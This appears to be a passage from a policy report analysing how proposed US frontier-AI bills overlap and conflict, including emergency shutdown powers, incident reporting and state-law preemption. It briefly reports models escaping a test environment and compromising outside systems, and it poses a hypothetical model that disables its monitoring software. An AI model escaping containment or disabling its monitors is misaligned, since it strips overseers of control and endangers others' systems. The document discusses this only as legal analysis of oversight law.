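Revenue tests create a different gap. The laboratory in the earlier comparison, which had no revenue and $3 billion in AI spending, would fall outside the Kill Switch Act, so Homeland Security could not act under that bill if the laboratory lost control of an unreleased model. The Risk Evaluation Act would probably require the laboratory to take part in federal testing, because the duty begins when a developer starts a large enough training run on a model meant for commercial use. But only the FRONTIER Act would let an official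 order the laboratory to stop using the model.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident that its sponsors cited. According to Lieu's office, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a testing environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill excludes events during "structured testing". Homeland Security could argue that the testing stopped being structured when the models reached the internet. But the bill also applies only to technology that a company makes available to others, so it wouldn't cover an unreleased model either way. The sponsors' copy is dated 13 July, which suggests they wrote most of it before the disclosure. The FRONTIER Act has no structured-testing exception for loss of control.

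The Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers from deploying a model if they refuse testing, but they could still deploy one that does badly in testing. The program would give the developer a report on the risks and suggest ways to contain them. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the program's options for controlling superintelligence could include nationalization. The bill is therefore mostly a way to collect evidence, despite its large fines. Its deployment ban has no delayed start date, but the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program. Read literally, the bill would prevent anyone from lawfully releasing a frontier model until the program opened. A court would probably avoid that result, but adding a sentence to delay the ban would remove the doubt.

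Warner's bill doesn't let the government reject a model either. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls the bill's testing requirement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime", since the NSA would offer only voluntary guidance after seeing the model. Yet the fine for skipping the NSA grows each day the model is available without that guidance, so the amount could depend on how quickly the NSA issues the guidance. The bill also directs the NSA to use resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and one of its cross-references leads to the wrong subsection. These mistakes are easy to correct, but staff will find them only if they check every reference.

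### Proposals known mainly from press reports

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have been negotiating the Senate's most closely watched proposal without publishing a text. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September that the proposal would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. Companies would have to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of some models, and states could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons. A few days later, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the negotiators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they had taken reasonable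 steps.

These terms could all change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described who runs the safety tests as the main dispute. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cantwell called for testing at the national laboratories. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on draft text. Rival sponsors who haven't seen the draft can't tell whether their bills conflict with it.

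Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, cosponsored a second Warner bill, which had no number when Cruz blocked a request to pass it in late September. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and require developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner's earlier bill also creates a board in the department, but that one develops evaluations and best practices, while the Safety Board could set enforceable standards. Because the two boards have similar names and would be in the same department, they are obvious candidates for a merger.

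Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, privately circulated a bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that evaluators under the bill would not need a license and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that does so.

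The table covers these three proposals. A dash marks a term that the reporting leaves open.

| Question | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Safety Board bill | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Unpublished draft; terms from aides and others involved | Legislative text offered on the Senate floor; terms from a press report | Leaked draft; terms from a press report |
| Models | Those with the most advanced capabilities | Frontier models | — |
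| Main duty | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Early access, safety plans, incident reports, compliance with standards | — |
| Overseer | Possibly the Commerce Secretary | New board in the Commerce Department | — |
| Power to stop a model | Government may block a release | — | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Court's role | Company may challenge the decision | — | Government must first persuade a court |

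Two other proposals would go further or in other directions. Legislation from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Cantwell released a framework on catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

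The proposals differ most over who has to go to court. Under the terms Rozen reported, the government acts first and the company has to sue to challenge it. Anthropic's bill would make the government go to court, so a model stays available until a judge agrees that it shouldn't. Cruz may be leaning toward Anthropic's approach, since Roll Call quoted him as preferring a role for "independent judges" over the authority Warner's bill gives the board and the Commerce Department.

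The FRONTIER Act makes a developer wait longest for judicial review. Suppose the Commerce Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0. If the developer applies for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, the Secretary has until day 40 to decide, and the order lapses on day 45 unless a final order has replaced it. Until a final order is issued, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Applying early matters, because a developer that applied on day 1 would get a decision by day 31, and the order would lapse a week later unless a final order replaced it. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could apparently petition the appeals court immediately, but the order would have no expiry date if the petition failed.

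### Duplicate, complementary and contradictory bills

Two bills duplicate each other if they do the same job. They complement each other if each does something the other doesn't and neither interferes with the other. They contradict each other if one forbids what the other requires, or takes away a power that the other grants. Staff need to classify individual provisions this way, because most pairs of catastrophic-risk bills are related in more than one of these ways.

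Incident reporting is the clearest duplication. A company that lost control of a released model would have to report the incident to the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act and to Homeland Security under the Kill Switch Act. The Safety Board bill would require another report within 30 days, or 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security. The company could satisfy all three bills by meeting the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, so they don't conflict. A clause allowing one department to accept the report and forward it would save the company from filing three versions.

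The bills use the phrase "loss of control" differently. In the Risk Evaluation Act, it includes any behavior contrary to an operator's instructions, which would technically cover a chatbot that wrote 300 words when asked for 200. In the Kill Switch Act, the phrase means that a system is pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. The FRONTIER Act uses the phrase without defining it. A shared reporting form would first need a single definition.

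The early-access requirements also mostly duplicate each other. A developer subject to both of Warner's bills would have to give the Safety Board access 45 days before release and the NSA access 21 days before, and it could do both on the earlier date. However, the NSA's access includes the model's weights, and anyone who stole those could run the model. If the board wanted its own copy, the government would have two copies to protect. Sharing a testing facility would be safer.

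The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act offer the best example of complementary provisions. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary order a suspension but doesn't expressly require developers to build the means to carry it out. Congress could add the Kill Switch Act's shutdown requirement to the FRONTIER Act without adopting the rest of that bill. Kennedy's Emergency Button Act would then be largely redundant.

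Federal testing could also complement private audits, but the current bills don't connect them. The Energy Department's tests would be classified, and the Risk Evaluation Act has no clause for sharing results with the Commerce Department or with the FRONTIER Act's IVOs. An IVO could approve a framework without knowing that a government test had found a serious problem. The developer would have a report but might not be allowed to show classified findings to the IVO.

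A bill can be stricter than another without contradicting it. Sanders's ban would forbid some models that could pass the FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks, but a company could comply with both by not building them. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill do contradict each other, because one would let the Secretary issue an order without a court and the other would require a court's approval first. Congress would have to choose one procedure. The conflict between the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act is harder to spot, because a company could obey both departments.

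### If both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act passed

Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Under this section, no other law authorizes such a restriction "unless such provision expressly refers to this section". An action that breaks the rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security shut models down, but it does not refer to the FRONTIER Act.

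Suppose a company earns $8 billion a year by selling access to a frontier model. While working for a customer, the model disables the software that monitors it, but nobody is hurt. This is a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act, so Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders the company to shut the model down. The company argues that only the Commerce Secretary had the authority to issue that order.

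Whether the company is right depends first on why Homeland Security acted. If the department states only that the model disabled a monitor and must stay off until the company repairs it, the FRONTIER Act's rule may not apply, because the department hasn't relied on an imminent catastrophic risk. If the department states that the model could attack the power grid within days and kill hundreds of people, the rule applies, because the danger to the public is a substantial part of the reason for the order. The bills therefore conflict over only some Homeland Security orders, and not at all before an incident, because the Kill Switch Act provides no emergency power until one occurs.

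A court would first try to give effect to both laws. *Morton v. Mancari* (1974) requires this whenever two statutes can coexist, unless Congress clearly intended otherwise, and *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) placed a heavy burden on anyone who claims that two statutes can't be reconciled. Here a judge could leave Homeland Security to respond to incidents and the Commerce Department to deal with imminent catastrophes. That reading is sensible, but it would be hard to apply in an emergency, when the same facts could support either label. Homeland Security's lawyers would have a reason to leave the most alarming facts out of an order, because those facts could put the matter under Commerce's authority.

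If the laws can't be reconciled on a particular order, courts usually apply a specific provision over a general one. That rule doesn't help much here, because the FRONTIER Act is more specific about the type of danger, while the Kill Switch Act is more specific about the triggering event and the department. Courts can also favor the later law. They compare the dates the bills became law, usually the days the president signed them, so the shared introduction date of 23 July is irrelevant.

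The company's case is strongest if the Kill Switch Act becomes law first and the FRONTIER Act follows. Congress would then have known about Homeland Security's power when it passed a rule covering every department. The Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to section 8, so its general grant of authority wouldn't meet the exception. Homeland Security would lose the power to issue orders based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. It would keep its other orders and the rule requiring a shutdown capability.

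The reverse order is more uncertain, because one Congress can't bind a later one. The FRONTIER Act can require an express reference, but a later Congress can create an exception without one. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), which concerned an old law under which reduced criminal penalties applied to past offenses only if Congress expressly said so. The Court applied newer, lower penalties to some past offenses even though the newer law had no such statement, because the rest of that law made Congress's intention clear enough. Homeland Security could similarly argue that Congress wouldn't have created a power to shut down dangerous models and expected it to disappear when the danger became catastrophic. The company could reply that the power would still be useful in smaller incidents. On the current text, the company would probably have the slightly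 better argument.

Congress has dealt with a similar problem in surveillance law. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required certain electronic surveillance to be conducted only through specified procedures. After the attacks of September 2001, the Justice Department argued that Congress's authorization of military force had implicitly allowed surveillance outside those procedures. Congress responded in 2008 by requiring that any exception in another statute be express. The FRONTIER Act includes this kind of protection from the start, which makes accidental exceptions less likely but also makes the omission in the Kill Switch Act more serious.

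If Congress passed both bills in one package, neither would be the later law. A judge would read them as parts of a single plan and would probably divide the orders by their stated reasons. Passing the bills together therefore wouldn't fix the conflict unless Congress also edited the text.

The company could also face two court cases. Challenges under the Kill Switch Act go to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, while a suit under the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule goes to the federal district court in Washington. Until a court intervened, the company would have to obey an order that might be unenforceable or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. Most companies would obey, so the result could be a long shutdown under an order that a court eventually found unlawful.

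The Commerce Secretary could avoid much of this by issuing a separate order after Homeland Security's consultation. But that works only if the two departments agree, and a law about emergencies shouldn't rely on their agreement.

### Clauses that would fix the conflict

If Congress wants both departments to have emergency powers, the shortest fix is an exception in the FRONTIER Act. It could read, "Subsection (l) does not apply to an order under section 2220F of the Homeland Security Act of 2002." The Kill Switch Act would create section 2220F, but staff would have to check the number before final passage, since another bill might have used it by then.

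A matching sentence in the Kill Switch Act letting Homeland Security issue orders "notwithstanding section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act" would also work, because it would satisfy the requirement for an express reference. But a bill shouldn't depend on another bill that may never pass, so a coordination clause can state that the exception takes effect only if both bills become law, in either order.

An exception alone would leave two problems. Officials who wanted to avoid the FRONTIER Act's hearing and time limits could use Homeland Security's power instead, and the departments could issue conflicting orders. For example, the Commerce Secretary might allow hospitals to keep using a model that Homeland Security had ordered the company to shut down completely. Congress would need to set an expiry date for Homeland Security's orders, specify which order prevails in a conflict, and send all challenges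 to the same court.

It might be better to give one department the power to issue orders and use the other for what it does best. Homeland Security could keep the shutdown rules, investigate incidents and refer dangerous ones to the Commerce Secretary within a day. The Secretary would then issue any order under the FRONTIER Act. Developers would still know what procedure the government must follow, which is the main benefit of exclusivity. But the government's response would depend on one official, and Lieu and Moran may have chosen Homeland Security because they didn't want that official to be the Commerce Secretary.

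Drafters often add that "nothing in this Act affects any other authority" to reassure agencies and committees. In the FRONTIER Act, that clause would contradict the exclusivity rule and give every department an argument for ignoring that rule. Any such clause should list the powers it protects.

### The executive order and the export controls

Bills can also conflict with existing executive action. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary framework that, according to King & Spalding, lets companies provide models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) noted that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5,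 which returned on 1 July. According to Lieu's office, Lieu said the department restricted access to the models because their hacking capabilities were so advanced.

The timing rule for statutes doesn't apply to the executive order, because a valid statute prevails over an order whichever came first. The exception is when the president has an independent constitutional power that Congress can't limit. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, is the usual authority for this rule. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule names the president, so a future order couldn't create a second system for suspending models over imminent catastrophic risk. A president might still claim constitutional authority to act in a national emergency, and the courts would have to decide that claim.

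Existing voluntary testing could continue, because a company that agrees to a test hasn't been forced to stop anything. Government pressure is harder to classify. Lawfare reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The FRONTIER Act applies to actions that have the "effect" of limiting a model, so it could cover such a request if the reason was an imminent catastrophic risk. But the remedy is to make the action unenforceable, which doesn't help much when the government never threatened enforcement. A company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator will probably agree anyway. Congress could at least require officials to record these requests and report them to the committees that would receive notice of formal orders.

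Warner's bills would replace part of the voluntary framework with mandatory access. They wouldn't contradict the order, since a company could comply with both by giving the government a model 45 days before release. But each bill should specify whether the voluntary tests continue. Otherwise, a company could complete a voluntary test and then learn that the new agency didn't accept the results. In August, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) released a letter from five Democratic senators criticizing the administration's case-by-case approach and unclear standards. Adding another set of tests without connecting them to the current ones would only partly address that complaint.

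The export controls are a harder problem because they rest on statutes. Commerce's main authority over exports of commercial technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would be the later law, and its rule that "no other provision of law" authorizes a covered restriction would apply to the 2018 Act. Commerce could no longer use export controls to withdraw a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have to issue an emergency order instead, even though the same Secretary would decide.

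The FRONTIER Act's rule wouldn't cover the restriction if Commerce justified it without claiming that a catastrophe was imminent, for example by saying that a model's hacking abilities would help foreign intelligence services. The export-control law exempts most actions under it from the usual federal rules on agency procedure and court review. Commerce could therefore face fewer procedural limits by claiming a smaller danger, which would give an official who wanted to act quickly a good reason to do so.

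The June restriction on Anthropic's models lasted 19 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would normally have had advance notice and could have requested a hearing. The department would have had to disclose the information behind the order for that hearing. But the Secretary would have had 30 days after the request to decide, so the restriction could have ended before any decision. Anthropic would have gained a clearer explanation and a defined procedure, but not necessarily a quicker release.

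Congress could close the gap by applying the exclusivity rule to any restriction based on a model's dangerous capabilities, including export controls that effectively remove the model from the domestic market. The rule would then need an exception for ordinary export decisions, such as refusing to let a developer send model weights to a foreign military. The two will sometimes be hard to distinguish, because a company that can't tell which of its users are foreign may have to withdraw a model from everyone. Congress could require Commerce to use the FRONTIER Act's procedure whenever an export restriction forces such a withdrawal, but let the restriction stay in force during the hearing.

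## Writing the clause on state AI laws

Most of the criticism of GAAIA focused on its clause on state law, which was less than three pages long. Sponsors may intend such a clause to replace only a few state laws on frontier models, but loose wording can also stop states from enforcing laws on chatbots, consumer products or medical software. GAAIA had this problem, as did the July text of the FRONTIER Act to a lesser extent. Trahan's later revision spares stronger state laws, but some rival proposals would still displace state law, so drafters will face the same problem.

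### How federal law displaces state law

Valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, but a president can't override state law just by announcing a national policy. An agency's regulations can displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue them. EPIC, a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), which is right about an executive order on its own but too broad about agencies. Jung argues that preempting state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches involved (*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026).

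Congress expressly preempts state law by including a clause that lists what states may not do. It passed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 to let airlines compete on price, and the act barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. Several state attorneys general later tried to police misleading fare advertisements under ordinary consumer protection law. The Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that the clause prevented them, because laws "relating to" rates covered rules on fare advertising.

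Courts can also find that a federal law preempts state law by implication. They do this when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room, when nobody could obey both laws, or when a state law obstructs Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver sued Honda over a 1987 car that had no airbag. A federal rule had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the suit because it would obstruct that choice.

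The statute in *Geier* had a savings clause, a provision that preserves certain state laws or legal claims. It protected lawsuits under the common law, the rules that judges have developed, but the Court held that it didn't prevent implied preemption. The savings clauses in GAAIA and the FRONTIER Act have a similar weakness because they begin "Nothing in this section", which limits the preemption clause but not what a court might infer from the rest of the bill. Beginning them with "Nothing in this Act" would protect more.

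A sunset ends a provision on a set date unless Congress renews it. In 1998, Congress passed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

Severability determines what remains of a law after a court strikes down part of it. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court removed an unconstitutional exception from a ban on robocalls and kept the ban. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a federal ban on states authorizing sports betting, along with the rest of the statute. Congress can include a clause stating which result it wants.

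### The wording of the two clauses

| | GAAIA, section 121 | FRONTIER Act, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws covered | Those "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Those imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subject areas |
| What states may not do | "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" such a law | "adopt or enforce" such a law |
| Subjects | Whatever a developer does with a model before release | Catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits, and incident reporting |
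| What states keep | General laws, common-law remedies, and rules on activities "upon or after" release | General laws that don't target AI developers, most rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, and rules on the state's own AI |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |

The FRONTIER Act's clause covers fewer subjects, and all three deal with information. It doesn't mention state rules on what a developer must do to make a model safe. A state could therefore still prohibit the release of a model that fails a bioweapons test, a prohibition GAAIA would have prevented. A developer would probably challenge it under the reasoning in *Geier*, because the FRONTIER Act weighs a model's benefits against its risks and the state would be ignoring the benefits, but the outcome is hard to predict. Sponsors who promise a single national standard should know that this clause sets one for paperwork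 and audits but doesn't clearly set one for releasing a model.

Neither clause is limited to frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's three subject areas have "frontier" in their titles, but the text under them refers to "an AI model", and the definition of a developer includes anyone who builds one.

### How the clauses reach children, patients and consumers

Texas prohibits developing an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. Bullock concluded that GAAIA would almost certainly have preempted this law, along with California rules on automated decisions and the Colorado law that replaced the state's earlier act on algorithmic bias. General criminal laws against child sexual abuse material would have remained, but Texas would have lost a rule aimed at the companies that build such systems, and GAAIA included no federal rule to replace it.

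State laws on companion chatbots are harder to classify. Suppose a state prohibits chatbots from encouraging self-harm. If a company can comply by filtering the chatbot's replies, the law regulates a product after release, and GAAIA's savings clause protects it. If the company can comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as a rule about training, which GAAIA defines as development. The law's validity would then depend on whether filters work well enough to comply, and could change as they improve.

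Bullock expects courts to consider a law's practical effect in this way. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no direct precedent. But the Supreme Court took a practical approach to similar wording in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding to the federal rules for slaughterhouses. California prohibited the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk, and the Court held that the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. So a state probably couldn't save a rule about training models from preemption by rewriting it as a rule about offering them.

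The FRONTIER Act mostly solves the problem for children by preserving state laws that specifically protect minors from harm caused by AI, but it gives adults less protection. ARI warned that drafting flaws could extend the clause to safety laws for patients and consumers. Its statement doesn't identify the flaws, but an obvious one is that the subject area on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring that the incident threaten a catastrophe.

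Suppose a 20-person company sells a model that ranks emergency-room patients by urgency. After several dangerous mistakes, a state requires the makers of such models to report each failure to its health department. The FRONTIER Act would probably block that requirement, because an AI developer would be reporting a safety incident to a state agency. But the model is far too small to be a frontier model, so the Act wouldn't require a federal report either. The state could avoid this by putting the duty on hospitals or on all makers of medical equipment, but its legislators would have to know about the problem before writing the law.

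The other likely flaw is in the savings clause, which lets states regulate the deployment and use of AI "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" regarding training, evaluation or release. This condition is best read as limiting only the savings clause, since the ban itself covers just three subjects. But a company could argue that Congress meant to bar states from imposing any duty on model training. Drafters could fix both flaws by replacing "AI model" with "frontier model", limiting the reporting provision to catastrophic harm, and deleting the condition.

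### Sorting six state laws

Testing a clause against real state laws is the quickest way to find out what it does. Three of the six laws here deal with frontier models, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with GAAIA. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new models and critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Illinois also requires outside audits.

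*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes two more California laws. AB 2013 requires AI developers of any size to post summaries of their training data. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The sixth law, Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, is one of the child-safety chatbot laws whose status under GAAIA Bullock considered uncertain.

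The last column assumes a federal floor with the FRONTIER Act's duties.

| State law | GAAIA | FRONTIER Act, July text | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Suspends the framework duty; may leave some incident reporting | Depends on the meaning of "new" | Leaves it in force, but the 72-hour federal deadline also applies |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Depends on the meaning of "new" | Leaves it in force, including fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
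| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53, and probably suspends the audits | Depends on the meaning of "new" | Leaves it in force, so a company may need separate state and federal audits |
| AB 2013 (California) | Probably suspends it | Leaves it in force, because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk | Leaves it in force |
| SB 942 (California) | Unclear; Trahan's office expected partial preemption | Leaves it in force | Leaves it in force |
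| Conversational AI Safety Act (Idaho) | Depends on whether companies can comply without retraining | Leaves its protections for minors in force | Leaves it in force |

Accounts conflict on what GAAIA would have done to the three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the bill "would not override those laws". Trahan's office said that GAAIA would "federalize" them and listed only AB 2013 and part of SB 942 as preempted. Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

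The text of GAAIA mostly settles the question. A safety framework describes how a company evaluates a model and decides whether to release it, and GAAIA's definition of development includes "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment" whether a model meets safety thresholds. So states could not have enforced their framework requirements for three years. The Washington Examiner's account is therefore wrong on the central duty of all three laws. "Federalize" is a fair word for the replacement, since GAAIA contained a similar federal duty and let state attorneys general enforce it, though state legislatures couldn't have strengthened it.

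Some parts of the state laws might have survived. Reporting an incident caused by a released model would be an activity after deployment, which the savings clause protected. New York could therefore have kept its 72-hour deadline for released models, even though GAAIA allowed 15 days. A company could obey both rules by reporting within 72 hours, so to challenge New York's deadline it would have had to argue that the deadline obstructed the federal system. New York probably also had a good case for keeping its rule requiring large developers to file ownership information, because that rule isn't about building models.

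Trahan's office may have overstated the effect on SB 942. A company can add a watermark after its model has produced an image, so the law seems to regulate the use of a released model. The federal text would support preemption only where a company had to build watermarking into the model itself. Sponsors' explanations can help a court interpret an ambiguous clause, but they can't replace its wording.

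A floor is simpler but still needs careful drafting. If it protects only "stronger" state laws, someone has to decide which laws are stronger. A state might allow five days for an incident report but require the company to publish it, while the federal rule allows three days and keeps the report confidential. It would be clearer to let states add requirements and to specify that complying with state law never excuses a company from the federal rule.

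### What counts as a new obligation

The FRONTIER Act's effect on the three frontier laws depends on the word "new", which the bill doesn't define. "New" could mean adopted after the federal law, in which case all three laws would stay in force. It could mean additional to the federal duties. California could then keep its 15-day deadline, because the federal 72-hour deadline is already stricter, but New York couldn't shorten its own deadline to 24 hours. Or it could mean any duty that a state law creates, which would displace most of the three laws immediately.

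GAAIA barred states from letting covered laws "continue in effect", and the sponsors dropped those words, which supports the reading based on dates. Their stated purpose supports a broader reading. In their summary, as Ripon Advance reported it, they promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and three existing state laws would already be a small patchwork. However, courts try to give every word some effect, which counts against reading "new" to include every state duty. The reading based on dates is probably the best, but a developer facing a large state fine would have good reason to litigate it.

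The term "substantive obligations" is also unclear about penalties. Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the FRONTIER Act's maximum for most reporting violations is $1 million a day. A larger fine for breaking the same rule isn't clearly a new obligation, so Illinois might be able to keep its fine even if "new" means additional to the federal duties.

Congress has better wording available. If it wants to protect existing state laws, it can limit the clause to requirements "first adopted after the date of enactment". If it wants federal requirements to be a ceiling, it can copy the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which preempt state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that this wording lets states provide remedies for breaches of duties that match federal requirements.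 State officials could then act when federal officials didn't, but not add duties of their own.

### Gaps in coverage

ARI's most practical objection to the FRONTIER Act is about timing. The clause on state law would take effect on enactment, but many of the federal duties would start later. The following timeline assumes that the bill is enacted on 1 March 2027 and that "new" is read so that the clause displaces existing state laws.

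| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | States can no longer enforce their duties in the three subject areas; developers must publish federal reports on new models |
| 28 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commerce Department to open its channel for incident reports |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have a framework and have hired a compliance auditor |
| One year after the department licenses an IVO with capacity for the work | Very large developers must have hired an IVO |

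California's law now requires large developers to publish a framework, but for up to a year no law would. For up to six months, a developer might also have no regulator to send an ordinary incident report to, because the 72-hour federal duty depends on the new channel. The Act would still require developers to report an incident to law enforcement within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The date for hiring an IVO could slip indefinitely, since the bill does not guarantee that a qualified organization will apply for a license. ARI expects the IVO market to take years to develop.

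Supporters can reply that the gap would do little damage because large developers already publish frameworks under state law and would look bad if they took them down. Developers probably would keep their frameworks up, but they could weaken them without breaking any law. The stronger reply is that if "new" refers to later laws, the existing state laws would fill the gap. Sponsors who read "new" that way could say so in the bill.

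Delaying the ban on state duties in each subject area until the matching federal duty became enforceable would fix most of this. Companies would briefly face both systems, or for longer if the Commerce Department were slow. But they would then have a reason to press the department to finish, whereas under the July text a delay would leave them with fewer duties.

Litigation could open a larger gap. A court could hold that the framework requirement violates the First Amendment by forcing developers to publish opinions about risk. Courts usually remove only the invalid part of a statute, and section 9 does not make the ban on state duties depend on the federal duties remaining in force. Developers could then face no framework requirement, state or federal. Congress can deregulate in this way, but the FRONTIER Act's sponsors presented the clause as part of an exchange.

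Drafters could protect the exchange with a clause such as "If a court holds a requirement of section 4 or 5 invalid, section 9(b) does not apply to the corresponding subject area." A developer would then have less to gain from suing, because state duties could return. The clause would help less with the First Amendment case, since a state framework requirement would probably have the same defect. It would help more with a purely federal problem, for example if a court held that Congress had given private IVOs too much government power.

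Critics of tying preemption to the federal law's status in court point out that one trial judge could revive several state systems overnight by blocking the federal law, and that an appeals court could suspend them again a month later. Congress could limit this disruption by letting state laws return only after a final judgment that the government can no longer appeal. That would leave a period with no enforceable rule, so the choice depends on whether Congress is more worried about that gap or about temporary confusion.

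### Temporary or permanent displacement

Trahan's office defended GAAIA's three-year limit as a way of forcing Congress to stay engaged as technology and case law changed. ARI objected that the FRONTIER Act's clause has no such limit. Congress could still amend a clause with no limit, but a sunset means that those who want to keep displacing state law must find the votes, rather than those who want a change.

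The argument for permanence is that developers need stable rules for investments that take years. A sunset on the whole system can also leave a gap in regulation. GAAIA's ban on state rules and its audits would have ended on the same day, so if Congress had failed to act, the federal system would have ended just as states regained their powers. State legislatures would have needed time to respond, and some meet for only a few months a year. Preempted laws generally remain on the books, so California could have resumed enforcing SB 53, but states without such a law would have had to pass one.

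Bullock worried less about the ban's effect on existing state laws than about it blocking those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. States have found it much easier than Congress to legislate on frontier AI. A three-year ban could therefore lock in rules written for the models of 2026 while more capable ones arrived. The internet tax ban suggests that a three-year ban can end up lasting much longer, although Congress had to vote for each extension.

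A better sunset clause would end only the preemption of state law and leave the federal duties in place. If Congress did nothing, the federal duties would become a minimum that states could exceed. Developers would dislike the uncertainty, but they would know the date years in advance and could argue for renewal based on how the federal system had performed.

### One rule or fifty

Obernolte and Trahan argued for uniformity in an op-ed that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes: "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines." They noted that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. A company can't easily train a separate model for each state, so in practice the strictest state could set the rule for everyone. People in Ohio would then live under a rule written by California or New York legislators they can't vote out.

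The existing frontier laws so far provide little evidence of high costs. Bullock described the transparency requirements in the three laws as substantially identical, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, found signs of consensus around published safety frameworks. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in all three states. The remaining differences in penalties and filings are a nuisance for companies that spend billions of dollars on AI, but they hardly justify overriding a state legislature.

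Audits could become a much more serious burden than incident reports, which a company can simply copy to another office. If ten states each required their own approved auditor to review the same framework twice a year, a developer would face 20 reviews a year. Each auditor might need access to confidential systems, and every additional person with access makes a leak or theft more likely. State laws could also conflict directly. For instance, one state might require developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests while another prohibits it. The case for a ceiling is therefore stronger for audits and the publication of hazardous information than for incident reports.

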